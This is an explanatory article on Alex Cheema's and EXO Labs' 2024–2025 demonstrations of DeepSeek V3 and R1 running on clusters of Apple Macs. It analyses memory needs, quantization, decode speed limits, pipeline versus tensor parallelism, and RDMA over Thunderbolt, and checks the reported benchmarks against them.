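# Alex Cheema's demonstrations of DeepSeek V3 and R1 on clusters of Apple Macs

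## What it takes to run a very large model on desktop computers

Between December 2024 and March 2025, Alex Cheema, co-founder of the start-up EXO Labs, showed two of the largest freely downloadable language models of the time, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1, running on linked Apple desktop computers. This drew attention because models of that size normally run in data centers. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made both, serves V3 using groups of at least 32 processors to process prompts and at least 320 to generate responses, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

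Cheema, a physics graduate with a background in distributed systems, founded EXO Labs with Mohamed Baioumy in March 2024. He told VentureBeat that his machine-learning experiments were taking too long on an old MacBook, and he wondered whether he could also use other people's spare devices. The result was exo, a program that divides a model among several computers. The company made it open source in July 2024.

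### Fitting the model into memory

A language model consists of parameters, numbers that the developer sets by training. It reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and calculates each new token using its parameters. DeepSeek V3 and R1 have 671 billion parameters each. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a common format, each model takes up 1,342 GB. At 8 bits, each takes up 671 GB, and at 4 bits, about 336 GB.

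Quantization stores the parameters with fewer bits. This saves memory but can reduce accuracy, because it rounds each number to one of fewer possible values. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit arithmetic, so the model's native size is closer to 671 GB than to 1,342 GB, and a 4-bit copy is compressed relative to that size. In a talk written up as AI Engineer's *Frontier AI at Home* (2026), Cheema warned that a 1-bit version of a large model may be less useful than a smaller model at higher precision.

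The table shows how many devices it takes just to hold the parameters.

| Bits per parameter | Size | RTX 5090 graphics card (32 GB) | M4 Pro Mac mini (64 GB) | H200 data-center card (141 GB) | M3 Ultra Mac Studio (512 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,342 GB | 42 | 21 | 10 | 3 |
| 8 | 671 GB | 21 | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 336 GB | 11 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

*Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025) ran V3 on a typical data-center server, with eight H200 cards and a total of 1,128 GB of memory. When Cheema began in December 2024, the largest Mac had 192 GB. The 512 GB Mac Studio arrived in March 2025, and Apple withdrew that option a year later, according to TechRepublic's *Apple’s Mac Studio Memory Limits Narrow Its AI Workstation Pitch*.

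All these counts are minimums, since a running model also needs working memory. Part of this memory holds the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far so that the computer doesn't have to recalculate them. DeepSeek designed V3 to keep this cache small, at 576 numbers per token in each of the model's 61 layers. At two bytes each, that is about 70 KB per token, or about 9 GB for the longest text that V3 accepts, about 128,000 tokens. The operating system also uses memory, and quantized files include some extra data for converting the rounded numbers back.

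In practice, a cluster needs more memory than the calculated size of the model. In *Running LLM on mac mini clusters, strategy and practice*, the blogger xichen1997 tried to load a 22 GB model onto two Mac minis with 32 GB in total, and exo crashed. In a 2026 talk, Cheema showed four Macs running GLM-5.1, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone may download and run). Its 754 billion parameters should take up 377 GB at 4 bits, but the download was almost 400 GB, and each Mac showed about 112 GB of memory in use, or 448 GB altogether. At the same ratio of memory in use to calculated size, a 4-bit DeepSeek V3 would need about 400 GB, so fitting it on six 64 GB minis (384 GB) would be tight.

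Macs compare well in the table because of their unified memory. In an ordinary PC, the graphics processor, which does most of the calculation, has its own memory, and the computer must copy the parameters into it over a comparatively slow connection. On Apple's chips, the main processor and the graphics processor share a single pool of memory. Nearly all of a Mac's memory can therefore hold a model, whereas a PC with 128 GB of ordinary memory and a 32 GB graphics card has only 32 GB of fast memory. *GreenBench* (2026), a study of energy use on a 48 GB MacBook Pro, found that the laptop's shared memory was enough to run 4-bit models of up to roughly 30 billion parameters without manual memory management.

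### How fast it can write

Once the model fits, its speed depends on two phases of work, which *Profiling Large Language Model Inference on Apple Silicon* (2025) describes. In prefill, the computer processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, each depending on the ones before. Willison explains in *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* that prefill largely determines the time to first token, the wait before an answer starts. Decode determines the token rate, the number of tokens per second after that.

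The two phases strain different parts of the machine. During prefill each parameter, once fetched from memory, serves hundreds or thousands of prompt tokens, so the limit is how fast the chip calculates. During decode each parameter serves one token, and then the chip has to fetch it again for the next. The limit is then memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the chip can read from its memory:

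maximum token rate = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

If a model must read 10 GB of parameters for each token and the memory delivers 200 GB per second, the machine cannot generate more than 20 tokens per second, even with a faster processor. Real rates are lower because this calculation leaves out the KV cache and software overhead.

Apple's M4 Max chip can calculate much faster than its memory can supply parameters. EXO Labs' *Running DeepSeek V3 671B on M4 Mac Mini Cluster* gives the chip's speed as about 34 trillion operations per second and its memory bandwidth as 546 GB per second. Each parameter takes roughly two operations per token (a multiplication and an addition), so the chip can calculate with 17 trillion parameters per second, but at 4 bits per parameter its memory delivers only 1.1 trillion. The calculating part of the chip is therefore idle more than nine-tenths of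 the time.

Data centers fill that idle time by raising the batch size, the number of requests that a machine processes together. If sixteen people are waiting for answers, the chip can fetch a parameter once and use it sixteen times, so total output rises almost sixteenfold with little slowdown for anyone. Someone running a model at home usually has a batch size of one, which also makes some of the software techniques used in data centers less effective. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) points out that an optimization may bring no gain if it relies on conditions that local use does not provide.

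EXO Labs argues that all this makes Macs "much better optimised" for a single user than NVIDIA's cards. Relative to its calculating power, the M4 Max has about five times the bandwidth of an RTX 4090, an NVIDIA gaming card. This means less of the M4 Max's calculating power goes unused, but it doesn't make the chip faster. The RTX 4090 reads its memory at 1,008 GB per second, nearly twice the rate of the M4 Max, so its maximum generation speed is higher for any model that fits on it. It also calculates about ten times as fast, which is what matters in prefill. *Native LLM and MLLM Inference at Scale on Apple Silicon* (2026) calls the M4 Max's memory comparable to that of high-end data-center processors. That is true of its capacity, but its bandwidth is lower than even a gaming card's.

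### Why DeepSeek's design suits a Mac

If V3 used all its parameters for every token, a machine running it at 4 bits would have to read 336 GB per token. An M4 Pro Mac mini, which has 273 GB per second of memory bandwidth, would generate less than one token per second, which is too slow to be practical.

V3 avoids this because it is a mixture of experts, a model in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. The first three of its 61 layers are ordinary. Each of the other 58 contains one shared expert, which processes every token, and 256 further experts, from which a small routing step picks the eight that score best for the current token. Each expert has about 44 million parameters, so the 257 experts in each of 58 layers total about 656 billion, nearly the whole model. Since each token passes through only nine experts in each of these layers, only 37 billion parameters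 are active, meaning used to produce that token. At 4 bits per parameter, producing a token requires reading 18.5 GB, an eighteenth of the full model.

Each token uses only eight of the 256 experts, but all of them have to stay in fast memory because nobody can tell in advance which eight the next token will use. Such a model is best suited to a machine with a lot of memory and only moderate bandwidth, such as a Mac with a large memory.

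Small batches help less with a mixture-of-experts model, because two requests in the same batch will mostly use different experts. The machine therefore reads more parameters and shares fewer of them between requests. DeepSeek gets around this by working at a scale that a household can't match. In its 320-processor decode groups, each processor holds a single expert and receives tokens from many users together, usually up to 256 at a time.

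### Splitting the model across several Macs

In December 2024 no single Mac could hold V3 even at 4 bits, so Cheema had to divide it across several. The exo software used pipeline parallelism, which gives each machine a consecutive block of the model's layers. Each Mac runs its layers and passes the intermediate result to the next. When the last Mac has produced a token, the process starts again for the next token. According to early documentation from EXO Labs, exo by default assigned layers to each device in proportion to its memory. For V3 on eight identical machines, that would be seven or eight layers each.

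The machines pass only kilobytes of data to each other per token. The delay of each handover slows the cluster down, and EXO Labs' *Transparent Benchmarks* calls it a common misconception that the cable's bandwidth is the bottleneck.

Splitting a model across Macs with pipeline parallelism adds memory capacity but does not make a single request faster, because the Macs work in turn. Four Macs have four times the memory bandwidth of one, but they don't generate text four times as fast. Suppose the model needs to read 10 GB from memory per token and each Mac reads 200 GB per second. One Mac takes 50 milliseconds per token. If four Macs share the model equally, each reads only 2.5 GB, which takes 12.5 milliseconds, but each has to wait for the one before it to finish. The total is still 50 milliseconds, plus the time to pass data between Macs. Splitting does increase speed when the model is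 too large for one Mac's memory, because a single Mac would have to keep loading it from disk, which is far slower.

EXO Labs measured this with Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on one machine:

| M4 Pro Macs | Tokens per second, one request | Tokens per second, several requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 95.7 |
| 3 | 39.7 | 108.8 |

For a single request, each added Mac increased the time per token by two to three milliseconds. With several requests, adding Macs increased total output, because the first Mac can start on the second request while the next Mac works on the first. Three machines delivered 2.2 times the output of one. This helps when summarizing a pile of documents, but not when a person is waiting for one answer.

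The test by xichen1997 ran into the same effect. With a 7-billion-parameter model spread over two minis, each graphics processor was busy about half the time. The blogger blamed the data transfer and concluded that the 120 Gb/s Thunderbolt 5 cable was too slow. But half is what one would expect from two machines taking turns, even over a perfect cable. (The minis had 16 GB each, which makes them base models, and those have only the older Thunderbolt 4 ports.)

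### The cluster of November 2024

Cheema's first widely noticed Mac cluster came a month before the DeepSeek runs. VentureBeat reports that four M4 Mac minis and a MacBook Pro with the M4 Max chip ran Alibaba's programming model Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B at 18 tokens per second. It also reports 8 tokens per second for NVIDIA's Nemotron 70B. heise's *Local AI* says the Nemotron run used four minis with the faster M4 Pro chip, joined by Thunderbolt 5, and doesn't mention a MacBook.

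Neither model is a mixture of experts, so every token requires all the parameters. At 4 bits, these take up about 16 GB for Qwen and 35 GB for Nemotron, so a single 64 GB mini could have held either model. The formula gives a single M4 Pro a ceiling of about 17 tokens per second for Qwen and 7.8 for Nemotron. Cheema's figures are slightly above both. Rounding could explain the difference for Nemotron, and the faster MacBook could explain it for Qwen. The cluster showed that linking the machines worked, but if the models were 4-bit, it generated text about as fast as one well-equipped mini could have at its theoretical best.

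Cheema told followers that such a setup might reach 30 tokens per second on a 4-bit Nemotron, adding "We're getting there". That is close to the ceiling of 31.2, four times 7.8, if all four Macs could read their memory at the same time. Doing so requires tensor parallelism, which splits every layer across all the machines. Cheema also acknowledged that a coming Mac Studio would probably outperform the existing cluster while using less power.

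VentureBeat's article also says that two M3 MacBook Pros ran Llama 3.1 405B at more than 5 tokens per second, which is harder to believe. At 4 bits, that model requires reading about 202 GB from memory per token, so even newer M4 Max machines taking turns could generate only 2.7 tokens per second. Either the quantization was much more severe or the figure is not an ordinary decode rate.

The five machines would have cost at least $8,795, rather than the roughly $5,000 VentureBeat reports. VentureBeat used $599 for each mini and $1,599 for the MacBook, which adds up to only $3,995, and those prices are for different models. The $599 mini had the plain M4 chip and Thunderbolt 4 (Apple, 2024). Only the M4 Pro mini had Thunderbolt 5, and it started at $1,399, so four cost at least $5,596. A MacBook Pro with the M4 Max started at $3,199, according to Notebookcheck.

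Even that figure assumes that each mini has 24 GB of memory, the smallest option, and Cheema did not at first disclose how much his had. With the full 64 GB each, four minis cost €9,356 at the German prices heise quotes. The Macs still cost less than the single NVIDIA H100 that VentureBeat compared them with, a data-center card priced at $25,000 to $30,000.

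## The DeepSeek demonstrations, December 2024 to March 2025

### DeepSeek V3 on eight Mac minis

In December 2024 EXO Labs linked eight M4 Pro Mac minis with 64 GB of memory each, 512 GB in total, and ran DeepSeek V3 on them at 4 bits. The cluster took 2.91 seconds to produce its first token and then generated 5.37 tokens per second, so an answer of 500 tokens would take about a minute and a half. EXO Labs also ran two of Meta's Llama models at 4 bits on the same machines.

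| Model | Time to first token | Tokens per second | Memory read per token | Maximum token rate | Share of maximum reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 671B | 2.91 s | 5.37 | 18.5 GB | 14.8 | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 s | 3.89 | 35 GB | 7.8 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29.71 s | 0.88 | 202.5 GB | 1.3 | 65% |

The times and token rates are EXO Labs' measurements. The other columns apply the bandwidth formula to the M4 Pro's 273 GB per second. The calculation uses the bandwidth of one Mac rather than all eight because the Macs work in turn.

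Surprisingly, V3, with 671 billion parameters, ran faster than Llama 70B. The Llama models are not mixtures of experts, so for each token the cluster had to read all 70 billion parameters of Llama 70B but only 37 billion of V3's.

The comparison is a little unfair to Llama 70B, though. At 35 GB, it fits on one 64 GB mini and gains nothing from the other seven. It might have come close to V3's speed on a single machine, without handovers.

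V3's speed advantage was also smaller than its design would suggest. Llama 70B reads 1.9 times as much memory per token, but V3 was only 1.4 times as fast. V3 took 186 milliseconds per token, Llama 70B took 257 and Llama 405B took 1,136. A fixed delay of about 90 milliseconds per token, plus memory reads at about 195 GB per second, reproduces all three figures to within 5%. Three measurements can't prove this explanation, but it is plausible. The delay would be about half of V3's time per token and less than a tenth of Llama 405B's, which would explain why the slowest model came closest to its maximum.

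Passing data between the Macs probably accounts for only a small part of that time. In EXO Labs' tests with a small Llama model, each extra Mac added two to three milliseconds, so seven extra Macs would add about 20. Software overhead inside each machine is a likely source of the rest. For every token, V3 has to run nine experts in each of 58 layers, or 522 small calculations, each of which takes some time to set up.

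One earlier result doesn't fit this explanation. In November, according to heise, four M4 Pro minis ran Nemotron 70B, which is the same size as Llama 70B, at 8 tokens per second. A month later, eight minis ran Llama 70B at less than half that rate. The four extra handovers should have lowered it only to about 7.4. Something else must have differed, perhaps the quantization, the software or the connection. The November machines used Thunderbolt 5, but EXO Labs didn't name the connection in its post on the December run.

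The post doesn't give the length of the prompts or the answers either. Without the prompt length, the time to first token of 2.91 seconds is hard to interpret, because prefill time grows with the prompt. The prompt was probably short. Hardware Corner later reported that a Mac Studio with Apple's much faster M3 Ultra chip processed 58 to 82 prompt tokens per second with an updated V3. At that rate, it would process roughly 170 to 240 tokens in 2.91 seconds, and the minis would have processed fewer.

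EXO Labs' explanation of why Macs suit this work may also mislead readers about the cluster's speed. It uses the M4 Max as its example, which has 546 GB per second of memory bandwidth, but the minis had the M4 Pro, which has half that. Applying the M4 Max figure to V3 gives a maximum of almost 30 tokens per second, twice the minis' theoretical maximum.

The speed looks modest compared with that of ordinary server hardware. In *How is Deepseek R1 on a Raspberry Pi?*, Geerling ran DeepSeek R1, which has the same size and design as V3, on a single server with a 192-core AmpereOne processor and 512 GB of memory. The model generated just over 4 tokens per second. The eight minis were about a third faster and would have cost about €18,700 at the German prices heise quoted in November.

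### Running R1 without exo

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. On a Mac, R1 needs the same memory as V3 and about the same time per token, but the user waits for many more tokens. At 5.37 tokens per second, 2,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than six minutes.

That month Awni Hannun, a machine-learning researcher at Apple, published *Run DeepSeek R1 or V3 with MLX Distributed*, a guide to running either model on several Macs without exo. It uses MLX, Apple's machine-learning library. The user installs the same software on every Mac, lists the machines in a file and makes sure each can log in to the others. A command raises the limit on how much memory the graphics processor can use, for example to 180 GB on a 192 GB machine. A short script then divides the model by layers, as exo did, and generates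 the answer.

exo finds the machines on the network and divides the model automatically, whereas Hannun's method leaves the setup to the user. The underlying technique was the same, however, and so were its limits. What EXO Labs had added was mainly convenience.

According to Hannun's instructions, R1 needs 350 GB of memory across the cluster at 3 bits and 450 GB at 4 bits, about a third more than the parameters alone. By that estimate, seven 64 GB minis, with 448 GB in total, would have had slightly too little memory for the 4-bit model, so EXO Labs needed all eight. Three Mac Studios with the older M2 Ultra chip and 192 GB each would also have enough memory for that model, and Willison priced them at $16,797 in a note with the same title.

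Some readers had trouble following the instructions. One tried to run R1 at 2 and 3 bits on 31 older Macs with 16 GB each, and the program stopped with an error once the machines had downloaded their parts of the model. Another had two 192 GB Mac Studios, which should have been enough for the 3-bit version, and reported that one crashed when its memory filled up.

### DeepSeek R1 on two Mac Studios

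On March 5, 2025, Apple announced a Mac Studio with the M3 Ultra chip and up to 512 GB of memory. Apple (2025) advertised that it could run language models with more than 600 billion parameters, and mentioned that users could connect several of the machines by Thunderbolt 5. Few open-weight models were that large, and one Hacker News commenter guessed that Apple had built the machine with a 4-bit R1 in mind.

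Apple then gave Cheema two of these machines with the full 512 GB. Gruber (2025), who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, reported that Cheema had them linked and running R1 within a day. Weinbach (2025), in *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, mentions also receiving a 512 GB machine from Apple at the same time. The demonstration thus served Apple's marketing as well as EXO Labs'.

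The two Macs ran R1 at 8 bits and generated 11 tokens per second, against a theoretical maximum of about 20. These figures come from an article by the blogger Java Tech Enthusiast, which links to a post by Cheema on X. The article is not entirely reliable, since it also gives 10.69 tokens per second for an 8-bit model with 70 billion parameters on an M4 Max laptop, whose memory is too slow for more than 7.8.

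The maximum for the two Mac Studios is consistent with their memory bandwidth. At 8 bits, R1's 37 billion active parameters come to 37 GB per token. The M3 Ultra reads 819 GB per second, which allows about 22 tokens per second. The extra data in a quantized file would bring this closer to 20. The calculation again uses the bandwidth of one machine, because the two took turns. If they could have read their memory at the same time, the maximum would have been about 44.

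Cheema's cluster reached half of the 22 tokens per second. In *Exo turns a stack of Macs into one AI supercomputer*, the consultant Valiukas gives a much higher rate for the same setup, 18.6 tokens per second, and credits it to the tester Ivan Fioravanti. That figure probably comes from a test of a 4-bit R1 on one Mac Studio. The article says the rate fell to 15.4 with about 1,000 tokens of text and to 6.4 with about 13,000, and Hardware Corner gives almost the same rates, 16.8 and 6.8, for the 4-bit model on a single machine. The article also says the machines ran out of memory at 16,000 tokens, but two machines with 1,024 GB between them should have had more than 300 GB to spare after loading the 8-bit model.

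Others found the demonstration hard to repeat. Valiukas quotes a Reddit user who owned two M3 Ultra Mac Studios and couldn't get the 8-bit R1 to run with either exo or Apple's MLX. The user got exo to work only occasionally, and then only well enough for demonstrations.

### What "the full model" meant

Gruber and others wrote that Cheema had run the "full" R1. He ran it at 8 bits, half the size of the common 16-bit format. Creative Strategies' *A weekend with Apple’s Mac Studio with M3 Ultra* points out that 8 bits is the model's native precision, so there was no more precise original. The Macs used a converted copy because MLX stores 8-bit numbers differently from DeepSeek, but Hannun expected the copy to perform about as well as the original.

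The word "full" also distinguished the model from much smaller ones with the same name. DeepSeek had released several of these alongside R1, and headlines said that R1 could run on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. Geerling objected that this was not the same as the 671-billion-parameter model. By that standard, even a 4-bit copy is the full R1, since it keeps all the parameters and only rounds them more coarsely.

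Confusion over precision may also explain a discrepancy about the number of machines. Cult of Mac's *How Apple accidentally made the best AI computer* says that EXO Labs connected three Mac Studios to run the full R1 with a longer context, meaning more text at once. Gruber and Java Tech Enthusiast both say two. Cult of Mac also writes that R1 needs over 64 times the 24 GB of an NVIDIA RTX 4090. That multiple comes to 1,536 GB, which is the combined memory of three 512 GB Macs and about what the model would need at 16 bits. At 8 bits two machines are enough, and even the longest text R1 accepts would add only about 9 GB. Hannun told a reader who asked about using four that two would do and that more would be slower.

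### Was there really no other way for $20,000?

Gruber put the price of the two machines at over $20,000, which is about right, since at the base price of $9,499 each they would have cost $18,998 before tax. Gruber knew of no other way to run the full R1 for close to that price, let alone on a desk, and called this an "exclusive advantage" of Apple's chips and their unified memory. In the same post, Gruber mocked Apple for advertising custom emoji when it had this capability to offer.

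The claim is fair if the alternative is graphics cards. Hardware Corner estimates that a 4-bit V3 would need 17 used RTX 3090 cards with 24 GB each, for about $13,000 in total. An 8-bit R1 would need at least 28, which would cost about $21,000 at the same price per card, not including the computers to hold them. Those 28 cards would draw about 7 kilowatts, more than an ordinary household socket can deliver.

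But R1 doesn't need graphics cards. When the new Mac Studio came out, two weeks before Gruber's post, an editor at ServeTheHome noted that the site was already running the 671-billion-parameter R1 on servers with AMD's EPYC processors. On Hacker News, one commenter believed a server with two such processors would have slightly more memory bandwidth than the M3 Ultra and about twice the memory for the same money, or roughly 1 TB for $10,000. That would be enough to run the 8-bit model on a single machine. Another commenter said a home-built server was no faster than the Mac.

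So Gruber was wrong that nothing else came close on price. The Macs' advantage was more in size, noise and power consumption, which matter a lot to someone who wants the machine on a desk at home.

### What the second Mac added

Other people were soon running 4-bit copies of the DeepSeek models on a single M3 Ultra Mac Studio. MacRumors' *Mac Studio With M3 Ultra Runs Massive DeepSeek R1 AI Model Locally* describes a test by Dave Lee, who reviews hardware on YouTube. The model took up 404 GB of storage, and Lee had to manually reserve 448 GB of memory for the graphics processor. R1 ran at 17 to 18 tokens per second, while the computer used less than 200 watts.

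The software affected the speed somewhat. KOCPC got 15.78 tokens per second with a copy of R1 in GGUF, a file format that many kinds of computer can use. Java Tech Enthusiast lists the same result, along with 19.17 for a copy in Apple's MLX format. On March 24 Hannun reported more than 20 tokens per second for V3-0324, DeepSeek's newly released update of V3. Hardware Corner gives 21.05 for a prompt of 69 tokens and 5.79 for one of almost 16,000.

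| M3 Ultra Mac Studios | Model | Memory read per token | Maximum token rate | Reported token rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two (Cheema) | R1, 8-bit | 37 GB | 22 | 11 |
| One (Lee) | R1, 4-bit | 18.5 GB | 44 | 17–18 |
| One (MLX format) | R1, 4-bit | 18.5 GB | 44 | 19.2 |
| One (Hannun) | V3-0324, 4-bit | 18.5 GB | 44 | 21 |

Lee's single Mac was considerably faster than Cheema's pair, taking about 57 milliseconds per token compared with 91. The main reason is that the pair ran the model at higher precision and had to read twice as many bytes, which accounts for at least 23 of the 34 milliseconds' difference. The rest could come from the connection between the two Macs, which Weinbach said behaved like a fast Ethernet link at the time, or from differences in software.

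The single Macs also reached only 36% to 48% of their theoretical maximum. They had no connection to other machines to slow them down, so the connection probably didn't cause most of the shortfall in Cheema's cluster. On the day of Apple's announcement, a Hacker News commenter had estimated that a 4-bit R1 would run at 20 to 30 tokens per second. The results were at or just below the bottom of that range.

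Running R1 at 8 bits, as DeepSeek released it, took two Macs because a single 512 GB machine can't hold the model at that precision. The pair cost twice as much as one Mac running a 4-bit copy and ran at roughly 60% of the speed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse the 4-bit copy's answers are. MacRumors says the 4-bit copy is slightly less accurate but gives no measurement.

A second Mac could in theory also shorten the wait before an answer begins. The programmer antirez explains that software can split a long prompt into pieces, so that one Mac starts on the next piece while the other is still working on the previous one. This doesn't help once the model starts writing its answer.

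The software would have to use tensor parallelism for two Macs to generate text faster than one. In March 2025, a reader asked Hannun whether Apple's software supported it. Hannun replied that an experimental version existed but was "too slow right now to be practical".

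## Independent tests and faster links between Macs, 2025

Most of the early token rates were measured with short prompts, which suit a Mac. A user who pastes in a long document or a large piece of code has to wait for the machine to process it before the answer begins. That work depends on calculating speed, where Apple's chips are weakest.

### Long prompts

In May 2025, SomeOddCodeGuy's *Running Deepseek R1 0528* reported a test of R1-0528, DeepSeek's update of R1, on a single 512 GB Mac Studio with the M3 Ultra chip. With llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running models locally, the Mac took 144 seconds to process a prompt of 11,090 tokens, then generated 1,662 tokens at 4.26 tokens per second. The whole job took almost nine minutes.

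This test used one Mac without exo, so it is weak evidence about Cheema's clusters. The results also depended heavily on the software. With Apple's MLX and a 4-bit copy of the same model, the same Mac processed the prompt at 189 tokens per second instead of 77, which cut the wait before it began writing to about a minute. It wrote at 11.2 tokens per second and finished in about four minutes.

In both runs the Mac spent roughly three-quarters of the time generating the response, because R1 writes a lot before it reaches its answer. Slow decoding therefore caused more of the delay than slow prompt processing, which critics of Macs usually point to. Waiting a minute or two before any text appears is still annoying.

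Prompt processing matters more for a coding assistant, which repeatedly sends much the same long text. In the talk that AI Engineer wrote up, Cheema pointed out that software can keep the KV cache for the unchanged parts, such as standing instructions and tool descriptions, so the machine has to process only the new text. This doesn't help with a new document.

### Adding an NVIDIA machine for the prompt

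In October 2025 EXO Labs tried a different solution, connecting a Mac Studio to a DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA computer with 128 GB of memory. The Spark calculates about four times as fast as the Mac but has a third of the memory bandwidth, so the Spark handled prefill and the Mac handled decode.

To continue the answer, the Mac needs the KV cache that the Spark has built, so the Spark sends it over the network layer by layer. It sends each layer's cache while still calculating that layer, and if the prompt is long enough, the transfer adds almost no waiting time.

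EXO Labs' announcement, which Willison summarized, gives these times for a prompt of 8,192 tokens and an answer of 32:

| Machines | Prefill | Decode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark | 1.47 s | 2.87 s | 4.34 s |
| M3 Ultra Mac Studio | 5.57 s | 0.85 s | 6.42 s |
| Both | 1.47 s | 0.85 s | 2.32 s |

The pair was 2.8 times as fast as the Mac alone, although the announcement's title says four times. The very short answer also raised this ratio, because the Spark speeds up only the processing of the prompt. At the same decode rate, a 500-token answer would take about 19 seconds on the Mac and 15 on the pair, making the pair only 1.3 times as fast.

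The total for the pair equals the sum of its two phases, with no time for the transfer. EXO Labs' formula suggests that this model needs a prompt of more than 10,000 tokens to hide the transfer completely if the cache uses 8 bits per number. A more compressed cache could explain the difference.

The bigger problem is that the test used Llama 3.1 8B, which is tiny compared with DeepSeek. The machine that does the prefill also has to hold the model's parameters, and a 4-bit DeepSeek V3 takes up 336 GB. Prefill would therefore require at least three Sparks, at about $4,000 each by Cheema's estimate, in addition to the Mac. The test showed that the division of labor works, but not that it solves the problem for the models in Cheema's demonstrations.

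Cheema demonstrated the idea again in the 2026 talk, this time with a MacBook. After some trouble with the Wi-Fi, the pair summarized a research paper in 4.8 seconds, compared with about seven for the MacBook alone. EXO Labs had said exo 1.0 would arrange this automatically, but the simpler USB-C version was still experimental and needed scripts.

### Why the answer slows down as the text grows

Decoding also slows as the text gets longer. In R1 measurements that Valiukas credits to Ivan Fioravanti, probably from one Mac rather than two, the decode rate fell by about two-thirds as the text grew from 442 to 13,140 tokens.

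The KV cache probably explains most of it. To write each new token, the chip has to read the cache for all the earlier ones. DeepSeek designed a compact cache of about 70 KB per token, but the software has to support it. SomeOddCodeGuy had earlier found llama.cpp reserving 157 GB for 32,000 tokens with V3, or nearly 5 MB per token.

If MLX stored the cache the same way in early 2025, a Mac with 13,000 tokens of text had to read about 62 GB of cache for each new token, more than three times the 18.5 GB of parameters. Increasing the text from 1,000 to 13,000 tokens would have added about 70 milliseconds per new token, while Hardware Corner's figures for one Mac show an increase of 89 milliseconds.

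The same explanation would account for the report that R1 ran out of memory at 16,000 tokens. The cache would have taken about 77 GB on top of roughly 400 GB for a 4-bit model, which is too much for one 512 GB Mac because the system also needs memory. This is another reason to think the figures came from a single machine.

By May, llama.cpp used DeepSeek's compact cache by default, which solved the memory problem by storing 64,000 tokens in less than 9 GB. Speed was still a problem, at 4.26 tokens per second with 11,000 tokens of text, possibly because the compact cache needs extra calculation each time the chip uses it. An earlier llama.cpp test was faster with more text. SomeOddCodeGuy's *M3 Ultra Mac Studio 512GB prompt and write speeds for Deepseek V3* reports that V3-0324 ran at 10.9 tokens per second with about 4,700 tokens and 6.7 with 12,700.

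### When more Macs made things worse

NetworkChuck (2025), in *I built an AI Supercomputer... again (2TB RAM)*, recalls linking five Mac Studios earlier in the year and finding the cluster 91% slower. Having the Macs take turns can't explain a drop that large, since it reduced EXO Labs' speed on three Macs by only a fifth. Something in the software or the network must also have slowed NetworkChuck's cluster considerably.

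For a cluster to write a single answer faster than one Mac can, the machines have to work at the same time instead of taking turns. Tensor parallelism allows this by splitting each layer across the Macs. With four Macs, each one stores about a quarter of the layer's parameters and uses them to calculate a partial result. The Macs then exchange these partial results and add them together, so that each has the complete result before continuing. This happens twice per layer, once after the attention step, which relates the current token to the earlier text, and once after the step that contains the experts.

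Each Mac now reads only a quarter of the parameters, and all four read at once. Hannun explained in a December 2025 Hacker News thread, guiand's post of *macOS 26.2 enables fast AI clusters with RDMA over Thunderbolt*, that this can make N machines nearly N times as fast as one. The difficulty is latency, the fixed delay before a message of any size arrives.

Cheema's talk gives an example. A model with 60 layers needs 120 exchanges per token. Over an ordinary Thunderbolt connection, each took about 0.3 milliseconds, so the total was:

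60 layers × 2 exchanges × 0.3 ms = 36 ms per token

That would have cancelled out the whole benefit for DeepSeek. One M3 Ultra needs about 48 milliseconds per token for a 4-bit V3. If four Macs divided that work perfectly, they would need 12 milliseconds plus 36 for the exchanges, again a total of 48, and two Macs would need 60.

### RDMA over Thunderbolt

Most of this delay came from software rather than the cable. Normally the operating system on each Mac handles every message, which takes processor time at both ends. RDMA (remote direct memory access) avoids most of that work by copying data directly from one computer's memory to another's. Data centers have used it for years, and Apple added it for Thunderbolt 5 in macOS 26.2, released in December 2025.

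Reports of the new delay differ. Geerling (2025) says in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* that the delay fell from 300 microseconds to under 50. Cheema puts it in the single digits, and NetworkChuck puts it at 3. Cheema's 120 exchanges per token would take 6 milliseconds at a delay of 50 microseconds and 0.36 milliseconds at a delay of 3.

These figures don't strictly contradict each other, since 3 is under 50, and they may measure different things. Apple's *Explore distributed inference and training with MLX* explains that the graphics processor does the calculation while the main processor handles the communication, so the two must coordinate at every exchange. A measurement that includes this coordination will be higher than one of the connection alone.

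Each Mac reads its own share of the model's parameters from its own memory and sends only small results to the others. Fetching parameters from another Mac would be more than a hundred times slower. Geerling puts the real speed of the connection at 50 to 60 gigabits per second, or about 7 GB per second, while an M3 Ultra reads its own memory at 819 GB per second. Geerling writes that RDMA lets the Macs act as if they had one giant pool of memory, and AppleInsider describes it similarly, but that is misleading about how the model runs.

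Exchanging data this quickly also limits the size of the cluster. As far as Geerling knows, there is no Thunderbolt 5 switch to connect several Macs, so every Mac needs a cable to every other one. Four Macs need six cables, and Apple's cost $70 each. Geerling had seen no RDMA cluster with more than four Macs, though more might be possible. According to Valiukas, three Macs don't work because exo's tensor parallelism requires the number of machines to be a power of two.

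Apple also supports a ring, in which each Mac connects to only two neighbors. This makes larger clusters easier to wire, but messages may have to pass through other machines, which brings back some of the delay.

### Geerling's four Mac Studios

Apple lent Geerling four M3 Ultra Mac Studios to try the feature, two with 512 GB of memory and two with 256 GB. Together they cost just under $40,000. Apple also supplied Weinbach with an identical set, and both published on December 18. Neither was part of EXO Labs, but Apple chose the hardware and the timing.

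AppleInsider gives the token rates from Geerling's charts:

| Model | Software | One Mac | Two Macs | Four Macs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 671B | exo | 21.1 | 27.8 | 32.5 |
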